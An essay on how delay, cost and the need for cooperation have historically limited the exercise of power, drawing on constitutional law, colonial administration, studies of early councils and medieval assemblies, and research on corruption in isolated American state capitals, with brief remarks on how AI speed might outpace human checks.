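# Frictions on the use of power: slow information, slow institutions and the need to persuade

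## What is friction on power, and when does it protect people?

Friction on power is anything that makes an exercise of power slower, harder or dependent on someone else's agreement. Political thinkers have long written about it under other names, such as distance, checks and balances, or the consent of the governed. The makers of constitutions created some of it deliberately, but a good deal more arose because horses were slow, clerks were few and most people would not do whatever a ruler asked.

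Three obstacles to the use of power are common. The first is that news and orders take time to travel. A Roman emperor could have a man standing in front of him killed on the spot, but a man in a distant province was safe until the order reached someone who would carry it out. The second is that laws and institutions take time to respond. When the US government dismissed a postmaster named Frank Myers partway through a term that had begun in 1917, he sued for the lost salary but died before the Supreme Court ruled in October 1926. The third is that anyone who wants to do something large needs other people to agree to it, or at least accept it. In the 1780s a campaign to abolish debts might have captured the legislature of one American state, but its backers would have had to win over many more states before they could impose it on the whole country. Slowness can also hurt the weaker party,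 as it did when Myers sought redress.

Whether friction is welcome depends on what it slows. Misuse of power means using power unlawfully or against the basic interests of the people subject to it, and it includes seizing or keeping office illegitimately. A lawful act can be a misuse, as when a parliament votes by the correct procedure to strip a minority of its property. A check is a person or body able to stop, reverse or punish a misuse. Friction may give a check time to act or may delay it, but friction is not itself a check. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presumes that friction is bad, since most of it only wastes people's time, but identifies cases where it is "load bearing", meaning that something people value breaks without it.

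### Delay, cost and refusal

Friction can delay an act, as a compulsory waiting period does. It can also use up scarce staff or money, or let somebody refuse, as a senate can when it rejects a nominee.

Police surveillance is a good example of how cost acts as a friction on power. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated that following a suspect covertly on foot takes about five agents at $50 an hour each, or $250 an hour. Doing this round the clock for twenty-eight days would cost $168,000 for one person. That cost doesn't prevent police from following a suspect, but it limits how many people they can follow.

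Investigators used a GPS device to track the car of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, for 28 days. In the resulting Supreme Court case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that cheap, hidden tracking evades two ordinary restraints on the police, limited resources and community hostility. Limited resources restrain the police through cost, while community hostility is closer to refusal, because police who have lost the public's goodwill find fewer people ready to help them.

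Incidental friction is friction that nobody designed, such as distance or the expense of detectives, which protects privacy although nobody intended it to. Designed friction is created on purpose, such as a second legislative chamber or a warrant. The Jones investigation ran into both kinds. A court had issued a warrant for the tracking device that was valid for ten days and only inside the District of Columbia, but agents attached the device on the eleventh day, in Maryland. Designed friction can also be very slight, such as a short delay before a social media post goes out, an example Frischmann and Benesch include in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*.

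The legal scholar Harry Surden, whose theory Bankston and Soltani build on, treats physical and technical barriers as a sort of unwritten right. These barriers hold back intrusive conduct without any law for as long as they last, but a new device can remove them suddenly and without a vote. Legislators who notice the loss can replace them with legal barriers.

### Brandeis and Madison

The best-known defence of designed friction is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Myers v. United States* (1926), a lawsuit over the removal of a postmaster. Under an act of 1876, the president could remove postmasters of Myers's rank only with the Senate's consent, which the administration never sought. The majority struck the requirement down, holding that the power to remove executive officers is part of the executive power, as confirmed by the president's duty to see the laws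 faithfully executed. Brandeis wrote that the Convention of 1787 adopted the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". He argued that its purpose was to use the inevitable friction among the three departments of government to save the people from autocracy.

Brandeis supported this by pointing out that the American states had denied their executives an uncontrolled power of removal before 1787, and that the Convention rejected every specific proposal to give the president one. He answered the complaint that a restricted president cannot do the job by arguing that a president's whole duty is to make the best use of the means Congress provides, and that Congress is at fault if those means are inadequate.

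A president who needs the Senate's consent to dismiss officials is less able to purge honest ones, but also less able to remove corrupt ones. The argument in Brandeis's dissent is therefore persuasive to the extent that one fears the president more than the president's subordinates.

Later Supreme Court opinions have nevertheless cited the passage repeatedly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separating Power* (2014). Even Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who wrote the majority opinion in *Myers*, had listed in an earlier case how each branch can bring the others to a halt. The president can defeat any bill with a veto if just over a third of either house supports the veto, either house alone can withhold all money, and the Senate can hold up every appointment. Justice Felix Frankfurter later conceded that such a government will sometimes lack the power to act quickly,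 but he thought this was an acceptable drawback. Deadlock can also endanger the separation of powers itself. When *Separating Power* was written, Congress was passing unusually few laws, and the president was citing its inaction as a reason to act alone.

Brandeis was defending friction that lawyers had drafted, while James Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), found protection in the size of a country. Madison was arguing for the new American constitution and was worried about factions, by which he meant groups of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by some passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. A minority faction can be outvoted, but a majority faction can oppress people through the ordinary forms of government. Since the causes of faction lie in human nature, Madison looked for ways to limit its effects.

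Extending the territory does this in two ways. A larger republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading anyone's rights. Where such a motive exists, the people who feel it have more trouble discovering their strength and acting together. Madison added that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and that the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need. Part of what they lack is now called common knowledge. Each must know that the others hold the same view before they can act on it together. Distance is an incidental friction here, but Madison proposed to use it deliberately by joining the states into one large republic.

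Madison also recognized that the argument holds only for a territory of middling extent. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of October 1787, a month before the essay appeared, Madison wrote that oppressors combine too easily in a country that is too small, while a "defensive concert" against officeholders becomes too difficult in one that is too large. The newspaper essay *Public Opinion* (1791) added that the larger the country, the harder it is to find out what the public really thinks and the easier it is to counterfeit public opinion. Madison reasoned that good roads and the circulation of newspapers effectively shrink a country, and so favour liberty where the territory is too big. A second newspaper essay, *Government* (1792), argued that in a large monarchy a good prince cannot see all that he ought to know, and a bad one need not fear that his subjects will combine against him. Bad roads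 could therefore keep both a faction and its victims from assembling, and Madison never offered a way to measure which effect was greater.

### Deciding and carrying out

Madison's bad prince could decide whatever he liked, but a ruler also has to get decisions carried out. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of power that people conflate when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, an imaginary despot who can shout "off with his head" and have it done if the person is at hand. Her subjects are hard to reach once they are out of her sight.

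A state's despotic power and its reach vary independently, which gives four combinations. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. The Roman and Persian empires had a great deal of despotic power but not much reach. Modern capitalist democracies have little despotic power but great reach. Their leaders cannot kill opponents or seize their property, yet the state taxes incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce its will within a day almost anywhere. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to having a great deal of both.

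In Mann's terms, incidental friction mostly limits infrastructural power, while designed friction mostly limits despotic power. An emperor faced few formal vetoes but was slowed by bad roads, whereas a modern prime minister has good roads but must get a budget through parliament. Mann found that infrastructural power has grown over history, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. That counts against the fear that a state with greater reach must become a tyranny, though Mann's account is a broad historical sketch and was more tentative about industrial societies than agrarian ones. Mann also expected greater reach to make despotic treatment of individuals and weak minorities more likely, and *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) raises the possibility that infrastructural power is used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

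The trend may be missing partly because rulers' tools spread to the people they rule and to rival groups. Writing began in the storehouses of Mesopotamian temples and served the bureaucracies of the first empires. By about 1000 BC, traders and village priests were using simpler alphabets, and loosely organised trading peoples came to rival the empires. States also take up tools developed by others. Mann notes that the Soviet state's systems of surveillance and accounting resembled those that capitalist firms had pioneered. But writing took most of two thousand years to spread, and people can suffer a great deal before their rulers' tools reach them.

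### When does delay protect?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why the order in which people speed up matters. Let A be the time an abuser needs to make an act hard to reverse, for instance by replacing the judges who might rule against it. Let C be the time other people need to notice the act, deliberate and mobilise against it. Both times are measured from when the abuser starts. Delay protects people only if C is shorter than A.

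Suppose the time needed to complete an action, A, is 60 days. Detection takes 10 days, deliberation 20 and mobilisation 20, so the total time needed to check it, C, is 50 days, and the check arrives with 10 days to spare. Now suppose technology cuts A to 6 days and detection to 1, while courts, legislatures and crowds move no faster than before. C falls only to 41 days, so the check arrives 35 days late.

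| Days | Starting point | Abuser and detection speed up | Everything speeds up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: until the act is hard to reverse | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Detection | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberation | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Mobilisation | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| C: total for the check | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| Outcome | 10 days to spare | 35 days late | 1 day to spare |

The last column shows that speed alone does no harm in this model. Dividing or multiplying A and C by the same number leaves their order unchanged. If everything took twice as long, A would be 120 days and C would be 100, so a uniformly slow world protects people no better than a uniformly fast one. Mowshowitz makes the general point by advising readers to watch relative friction as well as absolute friction. A version of the middle column for AI comes from Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, who doubted in an interview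 presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances which evolved to work at human speeds will carry over to AI speeds.

In the middle case, the check would still come 34 days late even if people discovered the act the moment it began. Making it arrive in time would require lengthening A by more than 35 days, perhaps with a compulsory waiting period, or cutting deliberation and mobilisation together from 40 days to fewer than five.

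Security engineers have used the same inequality for years. In *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of Sandia National Laboratories training slides on guarding nuclear sites, Aragon (2013) says the guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish after the first alarm. Guards come too late if the alarm is late, the barriers are weak or the guards are slow. Only the delay after detection counts, so a wall that the intruder climbs before tripping any sensor gives the guards no extra time, and a waiting period that runs in secret likewise gives the people it is meant to protect no time to respond.

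In computer security this idea is called time-based security, which Winn Schwartau introduced informally in 1999. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turned it into a mathematical game and looked for real timings in a public database of breaches. Among 150 hacking and malware incidents with exact figures, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the intrusion. Only four incidents had exact figures for both discovery and the removal of data, and in all four the thieves removed the data before the victims discovered the intrusion. That is a tiny sample, and a database of breaches is likely to miss many of the attacks that defenders stopped in time. The paper opens with a case in which detection was immediate but no air force was available to respond. In February 2014 an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked a flight to Rome, told ground control and flew to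 Geneva, where he landed at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight.

The model leaves out cost, which limits how many people an abuser can target more than it slows any one act. More seriously, it leaves out refusal. If enough soldiers refuse to fire, the act fails however fast everything else moves, so refusal can't be counted as a few extra days in A. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that holding power has historically required many cooperating people, including soldiers who could refuse, and argues that people lose this leverage once rulers no longer need their labour. People would then have lost a protection even if A stayed at 60 days and C at 50.

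## Did slow information limit what rulers could do?

A ruler needs news to give sensible orders, and an order has to reach people before they can refuse it. Until the nineteenth century, news and orders usually travelled only as fast as a person, a horse or a ship could carry them. Whether this made distant subjects safer depended on who held power in the ruler's absence and how rulers made up for what they couldn't see.

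### How fast news travelled

On 7 October 1571 a Catholic alliance routed the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto, in western Greece. The news took 12 days to reach Venice and 16 to reach Istanbul, even though Istanbul was closer. Measured in a straight line, as Joad Raymond Wren does in History Today, it travelled at just under 4 kilometres an hour to Venice and about 2 to Istanbul. Both speeds were ordinary for Europe between 1400 and 1700, when news generally covered moderate distances at 1.5 to 5 kilometres an hour, which is walking pace or less, kept up day and night. Better roads helped somewhat, but Wren finds that news did not speed up greatly before the telegraph, because until then somebody had to carry the message.

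Good organisation could make up for a longer route. Philip II of Spain, who had contributed to the victorious fleet, heard the news on 31 October by way of Venice, a well-connected hub for couriers. The messenger whom the fleet's commander sent straight to Philip did not arrive until 22 November.

Delays across oceans were far longer. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a history of communications in British India, sailing ships took four to six months each way between Britain and India. Because ships also waited in port for the right winds, a letter writer might wait a year or two for an answer.

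| Message | Date | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Lepanto to Venice | 1571 | 12 days |
| Lepanto to Madrid, through Venice | 1571 | 24 days |
| Britain to India by sailing ship | before the 1830s | 4 to 6 months |
| Bombay to London by steamer and across Egypt | 1830 | 59 days |
| News of the Indian Rebellion to London | 1857 | 40 days |
| Europe to India by telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | from 1865 | just over 6 days on average |
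| London to Bombay by undersea cable | 1870 | 6 hours |

A minister in London in the 1820s who sent an order to India was acting on news at least four months old, and the order took at least another four months to arrive. By then, the situation in India had had at least eight months to change since the events that prompted the order.

### Orders at a distance

A distant ruler has what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate to do what a superior wants when the superior cannot see everything the subordinate does. In *The Agency Problem of Empire*, a working paper on British colonial governors, Hill argues that the problem gets worse the longer misconduct can go unnoticed and the more it costs to look for it. Distance increases both and leaves the superior relying on the subordinate's own reports.

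Officials in Spain's American empire had a recognised procedure for orders that arrived late or made no sense locally. An official could declare "obedezco pero no cumplo" ("I obey but do not comply"), acknowledging the king's authority while suspending the order, and write back to explain why. The formula came from medieval Castilian law and was based on the idea that a king would never knowingly command an injustice, so a harmful order must rest on bad information. The king could insist, but the order had no effect until his answer crossed the Atlantic. Spanish law thus turned an incidental delay into something close to a designed waiting period.

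The formula worked equally well against good orders and bad ones. In the 1540s, Charles V tried to limit the colonists' hold over Indigenous labour through the New Laws, but officials in Mexico suspended parts of them. The delay restrained the king and protected the colonists.

A subordinate could also use distance to start a war. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the British governor of the Cape, set out to provoke one with the neighbouring Zulu kingdom. According to Hill, Frere and another official, Theophilus Shepstone, sent London false reports that the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, had a large standing army and was about to attack the colony of Natal. Cetshwayo's army was closer to a militia, and he had shown no sign of hostility. The war began in January 1879 with the rout of 1,200 British troops and their African allies. It killed many thousands of Zulus and cost the British government £4.9 million.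 London recalled both men only after the war was over.

In these cases, slow information limited the ruler in the capital much more than it limited those who held power locally. Distance took power from the capital and often gave it to a governor, a garrison commander or a group of settlers. Someone living in Natal or Mexico had more to fear from them than from the ruler.

Employers who faced the same problem spent heavily to reduce it. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in North America from 1670, worried that its agents would keep the best pelts for themselves. It paid them high salaries so that they would have more to lose if dismissed, made them swear oaths and searched cargoes. It eventually recruited almost entirely from the Orkney Islands, in the hope that men who shared a culture would behave better. The Royal African Company, which was founded in 1660 and traded in slaves,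 required each agent to find people who would promise to pay if he cheated, sometimes as much as ten times his annual salary. How far away an organisation could govern therefore depended on what it could afford as well as on how slowly information travelled.

### Taxing a harvest the ruler cannot see

Rulers also lacked information about people who lived much closer to them. Most early states depended on farming, and to tax farmers, a ruler had to know roughly what they had grown. A ruler who guessed too low lost revenue, and one who guessed too high risked driving farmers to revolt or move away.

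In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue that this ignorance helped produce government by consent. Local people knew what the land had yielded, and a ruler could learn this from them by giving them a share in decisions through a council. In their formal model, rulers are more likely to govern with a council when they find it harder to observe what they could tax.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a village harvests either 100 or 60 sacks of grain, with equal chances, and revolts if the tax leaves it with fewer than 40. A ruler who knows the harvest can take 60 sacks in a good year and 20 in a bad one, an average of 40. A ruler who doesn't know it can either demand 20 every year, or demand 60 every year and face a revolt half the time, which brings in 30 on average. Knowing the harvest is therefore worth at least 10 sacks a year, and more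 if revolts do lasting damage.

Now suppose the harvest is either 85 or 75 sacks, with the same average as before. A ruler who doesn't know which can safely demand 35 every year, and knowing would add only 5 a year on average. The less predictable the harvest, the more a ruler should be willing to concede to the people who know its size.

Stasavage (2020) argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* that villagers on a council can be honest with a ruler, rather than always reporting a bad year, as long as the two sides have some interests in common, such as defence against outsiders or avoiding a fight over taxes. Stasavage adds that the council doesn't need a formal veto, because its members have influence from knowing things the ruler doesn't. But this protection weakens as soon as the ruler can get the information elsewhere.

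### Testing the theory on 158 societies

Ahmed and Stasavage tested the argument on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists have studied and coded, ranging from small bands to large kingdoms. According to the Cato Institute's review of Stasavage's book, more than half of these societies had local councils, and about a third had central councils covering many localities.

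Nobody has harvest records for most of these societies, so the test uses estimates of what the land could produce. The economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak had estimated the most calories that farmers could grow, without irrigation or soil improvement, on each patch of the earth's surface about 10 kilometres square. For each society, Ahmed and Stasavage took nine patches and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how much the patches differ, which they call caloric variability. Where it is high, a ruler who knows what one valley produces still can't tell what the next one produces.

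The result supports the theory, but the effect is fairly small. Ahmed and Stasavage's *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* reports a coefficient of 0.064 on variability across 158 societies, with a standard error of 0.022, after controlling for region and geography. About 60 percent of those societies had a council of some kind. Since the measure of variability is roughly logarithmic, a society with twice the variability of another is about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council, and one with ten times the variability is about 15 points more likely.

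Differences between places are not quite the same as uncertainty about this year's crop, because a ruler whose family had taxed the same valleys for a century would presumably have learned which ones were fertile. Ahmed and Stasavage tried to answer this objection by using the Columbian Exchange, the spread of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. The new crops changed what each patch of land could produce, which made some of the old knowledge obsolete. Societies where the new crops increased variability more were more likely to have councils, with a coefficient between 0.03 and 0.04.

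The correlation has weaknesses as evidence about information. When Ahmed and Stasavage control for each society's principal crop, the coefficient falls only slightly, to 0.052, but the sample shrinks to 128 societies and the result is no longer statistically significant. The correlation also varies widely by region, from strong in most of Central and South America to close to zero in Africa and in much of western North America. Ahmed and Stasavage reply that their model predicts such differences, because variability should matter only where rulers have real reason to fear that people will revolt or leave. But Stasavage reports in his own book that low population density in precolonial Africa made it easier for people to leave, so the correlation should be visible there.

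A society could also lack a council because it had hardly any government for one to share in, rather than because an autocrat ruled it. In the same appendix, societies with some central political organisation were about 30 percentage points more likely to have a council than those without it, a much bigger difference than the one associated with doubling variability.

Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Land that varies a lot tends to be rugged, and rugged land is hard to march soldiers across as well as hard to assess. The coefficient is still 0.05 when Ahmed and Stasavage control for ruggedness, rainfall and rivers. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because controls cannot cover everything that makes a place hard to rule. People's ability to leave matters too. Among 172 Native American groups in western North America, Stasavage found councils in more than three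 quarters of those with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile, and in none with more than 25. He interprets this as a sign that people in crowded places had nowhere else to go. Reverse causation is unlikely, because farmers probably could not have changed their terrain to get a council. But the data describe each society at only one point in time, so they cannot show that a particular ruler called a council because the harvest was hard to judge.

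### Bureaucrats instead of councils

A ruler could also find out about harvests by sending officials to measure them. Unlike council members, whom the ruler does not choose and cannot easily replace, these officials owe their jobs to the ruler. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, Stasavage describes autocracy as the point at which rulers could govern through such officials and no longer needed the people's active participation. They still needed tacit consent, meaning that people did not revolt.

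If officials could replace councils, variability should matter less where a ruler had officials, and the data fit this. About a third of the societies in the sample had full-time officials from outside the ruler's family. Among societies without such officials, Stasavage found considerably higher variability where there was a council than where there wasn't, but among societies with them, variability was nearly the same either way. The group with officials is smaller, so a weak link would be harder to detect in it. The comparison is also between different societies, so it doesn't show that any ruler who hired officials went on to dismiss a council.

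Stasavage argues more broadly that advances in measurement and administration often undermined "early democracy", meaning rule shared with a council or assembly whose members did not depend on the ruler. China is the main example. In a Chinese legend, Yu the Great, the first emperor of the Xia dynasty, toured nine provinces and set each one's taxes by the quality of its soil. By the late fourteenth century, the Ming state was drawing "fish scale" maps, named for the shape of the plots on them, which recorded soil quality field by field and served as a basis for tax rates. Aztec officials used picture signs to record soil types in their registers. England's Domesday Book (1087), which recorded the kingdom's taxable wealth, had little or nothing about soil.

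Stasavage estimates that Song China in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphate in Iraq around 850 collected more than ten times as much revenue, relative to the size of their economies, as the kings of England and France did around 1300. Philip IV of France, whom historians often credit with centralising the monarchy, had a permanent central staff of a few dozen people and spent much of his reign negotiating with local groups for money. European assemblies developed under kings who could not have collected much revenue without them.

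A soil map is an example of what the political scientist James Scott called legibility. He argued that states rearrange society so that outsiders can understand it, by giving people fixed surnames, standardising weights and measures and registering every plot of land with its owner. Villagers may know who farms which field under local custom, but a tax collector from the capital needs a register to find out without asking them. Stasavage borrows the term to explain why intensive farming favoured bureaucracy. Terraces, irrigation and regular crop rotation make a landscape more uniform, so an official can estimate its output without knowing the place. The same reasoning would apply to anything else that reduces officials' need for local knowledge, including AI.

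Legibility can benefit the people it exposes. Chinese scholars admired the story of Yu because they thought taxes based on soil were fairer than taxes based on guesswork. A farmer on poor land might well prefer an accurate assessor to an ignorant one. But a ruler who knew the soil no longer needed to consult farmers, which mattered most when a later ruler wanted more than was fair.

Technology had no single effect either. Stasavage expected writing to favour autocracy, because officials need records, but societies with writing were just as likely to have councils as those without it. His expectation had only indirect support. Among societies with writing, the link between variability and councils disappeared, as it did among those with bureaucrats. Stasavage also thinks that larger societies tended towards autocracy, partly because distance made it hard to attend an assembly. But the Independent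 Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) reports that a *Science Advances* study of 31 premodern societies found no automatic link between growth and autocracy, and points instead to how governments funded themselves.

The order in which states developed bureaucracies and assemblies may have mattered more than the tools rulers had. When Arab armies conquered Iraq in the seventh century, they took over a tax bureaucracy that the Sasanian Persians had built not long before, and the caliphs soon had little need for the consultation that had been normal in Arabia. European states built strong bureaucracies only after their assemblies were well established, and Stasavage argues that people who were already used to acting together could supervise the officials. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri 2012) reports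 a related pattern outside Europe, where countries that had states early tend to be less democratic now. In their own sample, however, Ahmed and Stasavage found no clear relation between the degree of early political integration and limits on executives today, while former council government was associated with limits about one point stronger on a seven-point scale.

### Did the telegraph tighten control?

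The telegraph is a better test than soil maps of whether faster information gives a ruler more control, because it reached colonial governments within a few decades. Soil maps spread over many centuries, while much else was also changing.

The usual view is that slow information did limit rulers, and contemporaries thought so too. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who brought the telegraph to India, wrote in 1854 that Calcutta and Bombay could now settle in less than a day what once took a month, and called it "a political reinforcement". Headrick describes how the British and French governments used land lines and short undersea cables to intervene in the conduct of operations during the Crimean War. When the Indian Rebellion broke out in 1857, India had only its trunk lines, but British officials credited them with saving the colony. *The Times*'s correspondent thought that without the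 telegraph the commander-in-chief would lose the effect of half his force. These judgements were made during the war by people on the winning side, but commanders moving troops between cities plainly gain from learning within hours where to send them.

Hill looked for an effect on ordinary government in the salaries of colonial governors. The idea is that an employer who cannot watch an employee can make dismissal a serious punishment by paying more than the employee would earn elsewhere. Leaving aside interest, the size of the punishment is about B × (n − x), where B is the yearly premium over the next best job, n is the number of years the governor could otherwise expect to serve, and x is the time between misconduct and dismissal, during which the governor still collects the premium. A telegraph cable shortens x, so London could threaten the same punishment with a smaller premium, and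 governors' pay should have fallen when the cable arrived.

Hill collected 2,581 observations of governors' salaries from the Colonial Office's annual lists for 1864 to 1910. The arrival of the telegraph served as a natural experiment, because ships laid cable from one place to the next and the date a colony was connected depended mostly on where it lay along the route. After connection, governors' pay fell by an estimated £34 a year, with a standard error of £30, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Hill concludes that the Colonial Office was not using high pay to keep governors honest.

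This result is very weak evidence about control. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a governor earned a premium of £1,000, had ten years left to serve and could expect dismissal three months after misbehaving. Dismissal would cost the governor about £9,750. If the telegraph cut the delay to a week, the governor would stand to lose the same amount with a premium of about £977. Hill's theory would then predict a pay cut of only £23, which is too small for these data to distinguish from zero. Steamships had also removed most of the delay by the 1860s, and London could have supervised a governor far more closely without changing the salary.

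Hill thinks the Colonial Office relied mainly on people nearby to oversee its governors. From 1848, when Nova Scotia gained control of its domestic affairs, Britain gave more and more power over policy to elected assemblies in colonies with many settlers, along with access to the information they needed to judge a governor. Ahmed and Stasavage describe a ruler who makes the same bargain by calling a council. Many of these grants came before the undersea cables, so London was sharing power to deal with its ignorance before it had faster messages. But local overseers protect only the people they represent. The Cape had had such a government since 1872, six years before Frere set out to start his war. Foreign policy stayed outside the assembly's control, and Hill suggests that colonists who wanted cheap land may have been among those urging Frere on.

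Paul Fletcher's *Communicating Empire* (2012) tests the usual view more directly by examining official correspondence in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where the British installed a telegraph in 1858. Historians had suggested that the telegraph let colonial governments prevent trouble instead of only responding to it afterwards. Fletcher began with a similar hypothesis, that faster communication might have centralised the empire and weakened its governors. He compared telegrams with letters and memos, both between London and Ceylon and between the governor and officials around the island, and concluded that the telegraph did not transform how the colony's government worked. It became a useful but limited channel alongside the others.

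Fletcher's study includes a cholera outbreak in 1877, a riot in 1883 and the collapse of a major bank, so it is harder to reconcile with Headrick by arguing that the telegraph mattered in emergencies but not in routine work. However, none of these emergencies was a war, and a small island is easier to govern by letter than a subcontinent. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that the telegraph helped the British move soldiers in India but changed everyday administration much less than its promoters expected.

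Sending messages a thousand times faster made so little difference partly because transmission was only one of the delays. When Dalhousie complained to London in 1852 about the slowness of Indian business, he blamed distance, but also the number of officials and boards that had to give an opinion and the habit of asking for more information. A cable shortened only the delay caused by distance, so a government that received a telegram in six hours might still take months to decide what to do about it.

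Telegrams were also expensive. On the first lines to India, twenty words cost £2 17s, so officials had good reason to leave out details that a superior would need to second-guess a decision. Nor did speed make reports more truthful. Hill points out that better communication alone would not have prevented the Zulu War, because Frere, the governor who wanted it, was also writing the reports. London also needed a source that Frere did not control. Even a well-informed superior has to rely on people on the spot to carry out orders.

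Faster messages can also help the people a ruler is trying to control. The Persian and Roman courier systems carried mainly official messages. Britain could not afford to reserve its cables and mail steamers for official use, so it opened them to paying customers from the start, and within India telegrams became cheap enough for the middle class. When the British divided the province of Bengal in 1905, news of a boycott of British goods spread across India by post and telegraph. Later the Indian National Congress used both to keep in touch with its regional offices while Gandhi was in prison, and saboteurs cut the wires when the government needed them. The opposition was using the telegraph about fifty years after Dalhousie's engineers began stringing wire, while writing had taken far longer to spread beyond rulers. Headrick concludes that the network undermined the empire that built it,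 but its effect is hard to separate from those of two world wars and everything else that weakened Britain, and British rule in India lasted 77 years after the cable reached Bombay.

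## Did slow information also hide abuses?

Slow information limited what rulers knew about their subjects and also what other people knew about rulers. Voters can't punish a theft they never hear about, and an assembly that first meets after a king has spent its money can object but can't stop the spending. Frere's false reports about the Zulu similarly kept ministers in London ignorant.

### Assemblies that had to travel

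Members of a medieval assembly had to travel to it in person, over poor roads and at great expense. Stasavage (2010) argues in *When Distance Mattered* that this made active assemblies much easier to sustain in compact states. Towns that lent a king money wanted to watch how he spent it. An assembly could inspect the accounts and change the spending if it met every year, but not if it met every three years. Refusing a tax took only one meeting, so Stasavage expected distance to affect how often assemblies met and whether they oversaw spending, but not whether they could veto taxes.

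To test this, he compiled records on 30 European states between 1250 and 1800. Bologna Pavlik and Young (2017), who reuse the data in *The Legacy of Representation in Medieval Europe for Incomes and Institutions Today*, explain that he coded each state at 50-year intervals but could include only 24 states in his own analysis because of gaps in other variables. One of his measures of size was the average straight-line distance a representative would have had to travel. He also controlled for population and for the threat of war, which gave kings a separate reason to call an assembly.

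*State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development* (Møller 2017) reports that assemblies met more than once every two years on average in the smallest quarter of states, and less than once every three years in the largest quarter. Larger states were also less likely to have an assembly at all, or to have one that oversaw spending. Stasavage had predicted that size would have no relation to whether an assembly could veto taxes, and Møller found none. This gives the prediction only limited support, because Denmark and Naples were the only states with assemblies that lacked a veto, which left hardly any variation for distance to explain.

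France offers a better test, because many of its regions had assemblies. Stasavage used the pattern across Europe to predict how often each regional assembly met, and the predictions were reasonably good for 11 of 13 regions. The assemblies of Normandy and Brittany met surprisingly often for the size of their territory. Stasavage admitted in an interview with Novak and Slauter (2012), *Small States, Big Credit*, that the effect of distance is hard to prove, because states did not change much in size over time, and that some of his coding was closer to educated guesswork.

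These assemblies did not check power on everyone's behalf. In the city-states, where assemblies were most active, the merchants who dominated them also lent to the government, which repaid them from taxes that fell hardest on the poor. The difficulty of travel could also affect who took part. In ancient Greece and Rome, citizens attended assemblies in person, which was easier for townspeople than for the farmers who outnumbered them.

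A written complaint is easier to send than a delegate, but somebody still has to read it. From the seventh century, Chinese subjects could petition the emperor about abuses by his officials. *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy* (Moriguchi and Sng, 2022) describes how the Qing emperors Qianlong and Jiaqing each encouraged petitions on coming to the throne. Both soon reversed course because they could not handle the flood of complaints. China in 1800 had about 20,000 ranked officials for a population that may have exceeded 300 million. A similar system worked reasonably well in Tokugawa Japan, which was much smaller and where the authorities regularly punished corrupt officials, as well as petitioners who lied. Faster couriers would not have solved the Qing emperors' problem, and might have made it worse by bringing more complaints to the same few readers.

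### Corruption in remote state capitals

Distance can hide abuses even when messages arrive instantly. Campante and Do (2014), in *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability, and Corruption*, compared the 48 mainland American states, some of which have capitals far from where most of their people live. They measured a capital's isolation by the average (logarithmic) distance between residents and the capital, and measured corruption mainly by the number of federal corruption convictions, relative to population, between 1976 and 2002.

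A state whose capital was one standard deviation more isolated had about 0.75 standard deviations more corruption. Earlier research had found a smaller difference for education, about half a standard deviation. The isolation of a state's largest city made no difference once Campante and Do accounted for the isolation of its capital. States with isolated capitals did not have more federal drug cases, so overzealous federal prosecutors are unlikely to explain the link with corruption.

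Corrupt politicians might have chosen remote capitals, or driven people away from them. To address this, Campante and Do used the geographical centre of each state. Legislators often put the capital near the centre because travel was slow and they wanted a site that was fair to everyone, but people do not necessarily settle there. Campante and Do predicted each capital's isolation from how far the population lived from the state's centre, and the predicted isolation was still linked with corruption. Their sample is small, though, and the prediction is only moderately strong.

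They also examined how distance might reduce scrutiny. Among 436 newspapers, those with readers farther from the capital generally covered state politics less. In a 1998 survey in California, Georgia and Illinois, people farther from the capital were less likely to be able to name a candidate for governor, although they were just as interested in public affairs in general. Turnout for governor averaged about 45 percent, and was about 1.5 percentage points lower with each doubling of a county's distance from the capital. This difference was much smaller when the election coincided with a presidential one, which brings people to the polls for other reasons.

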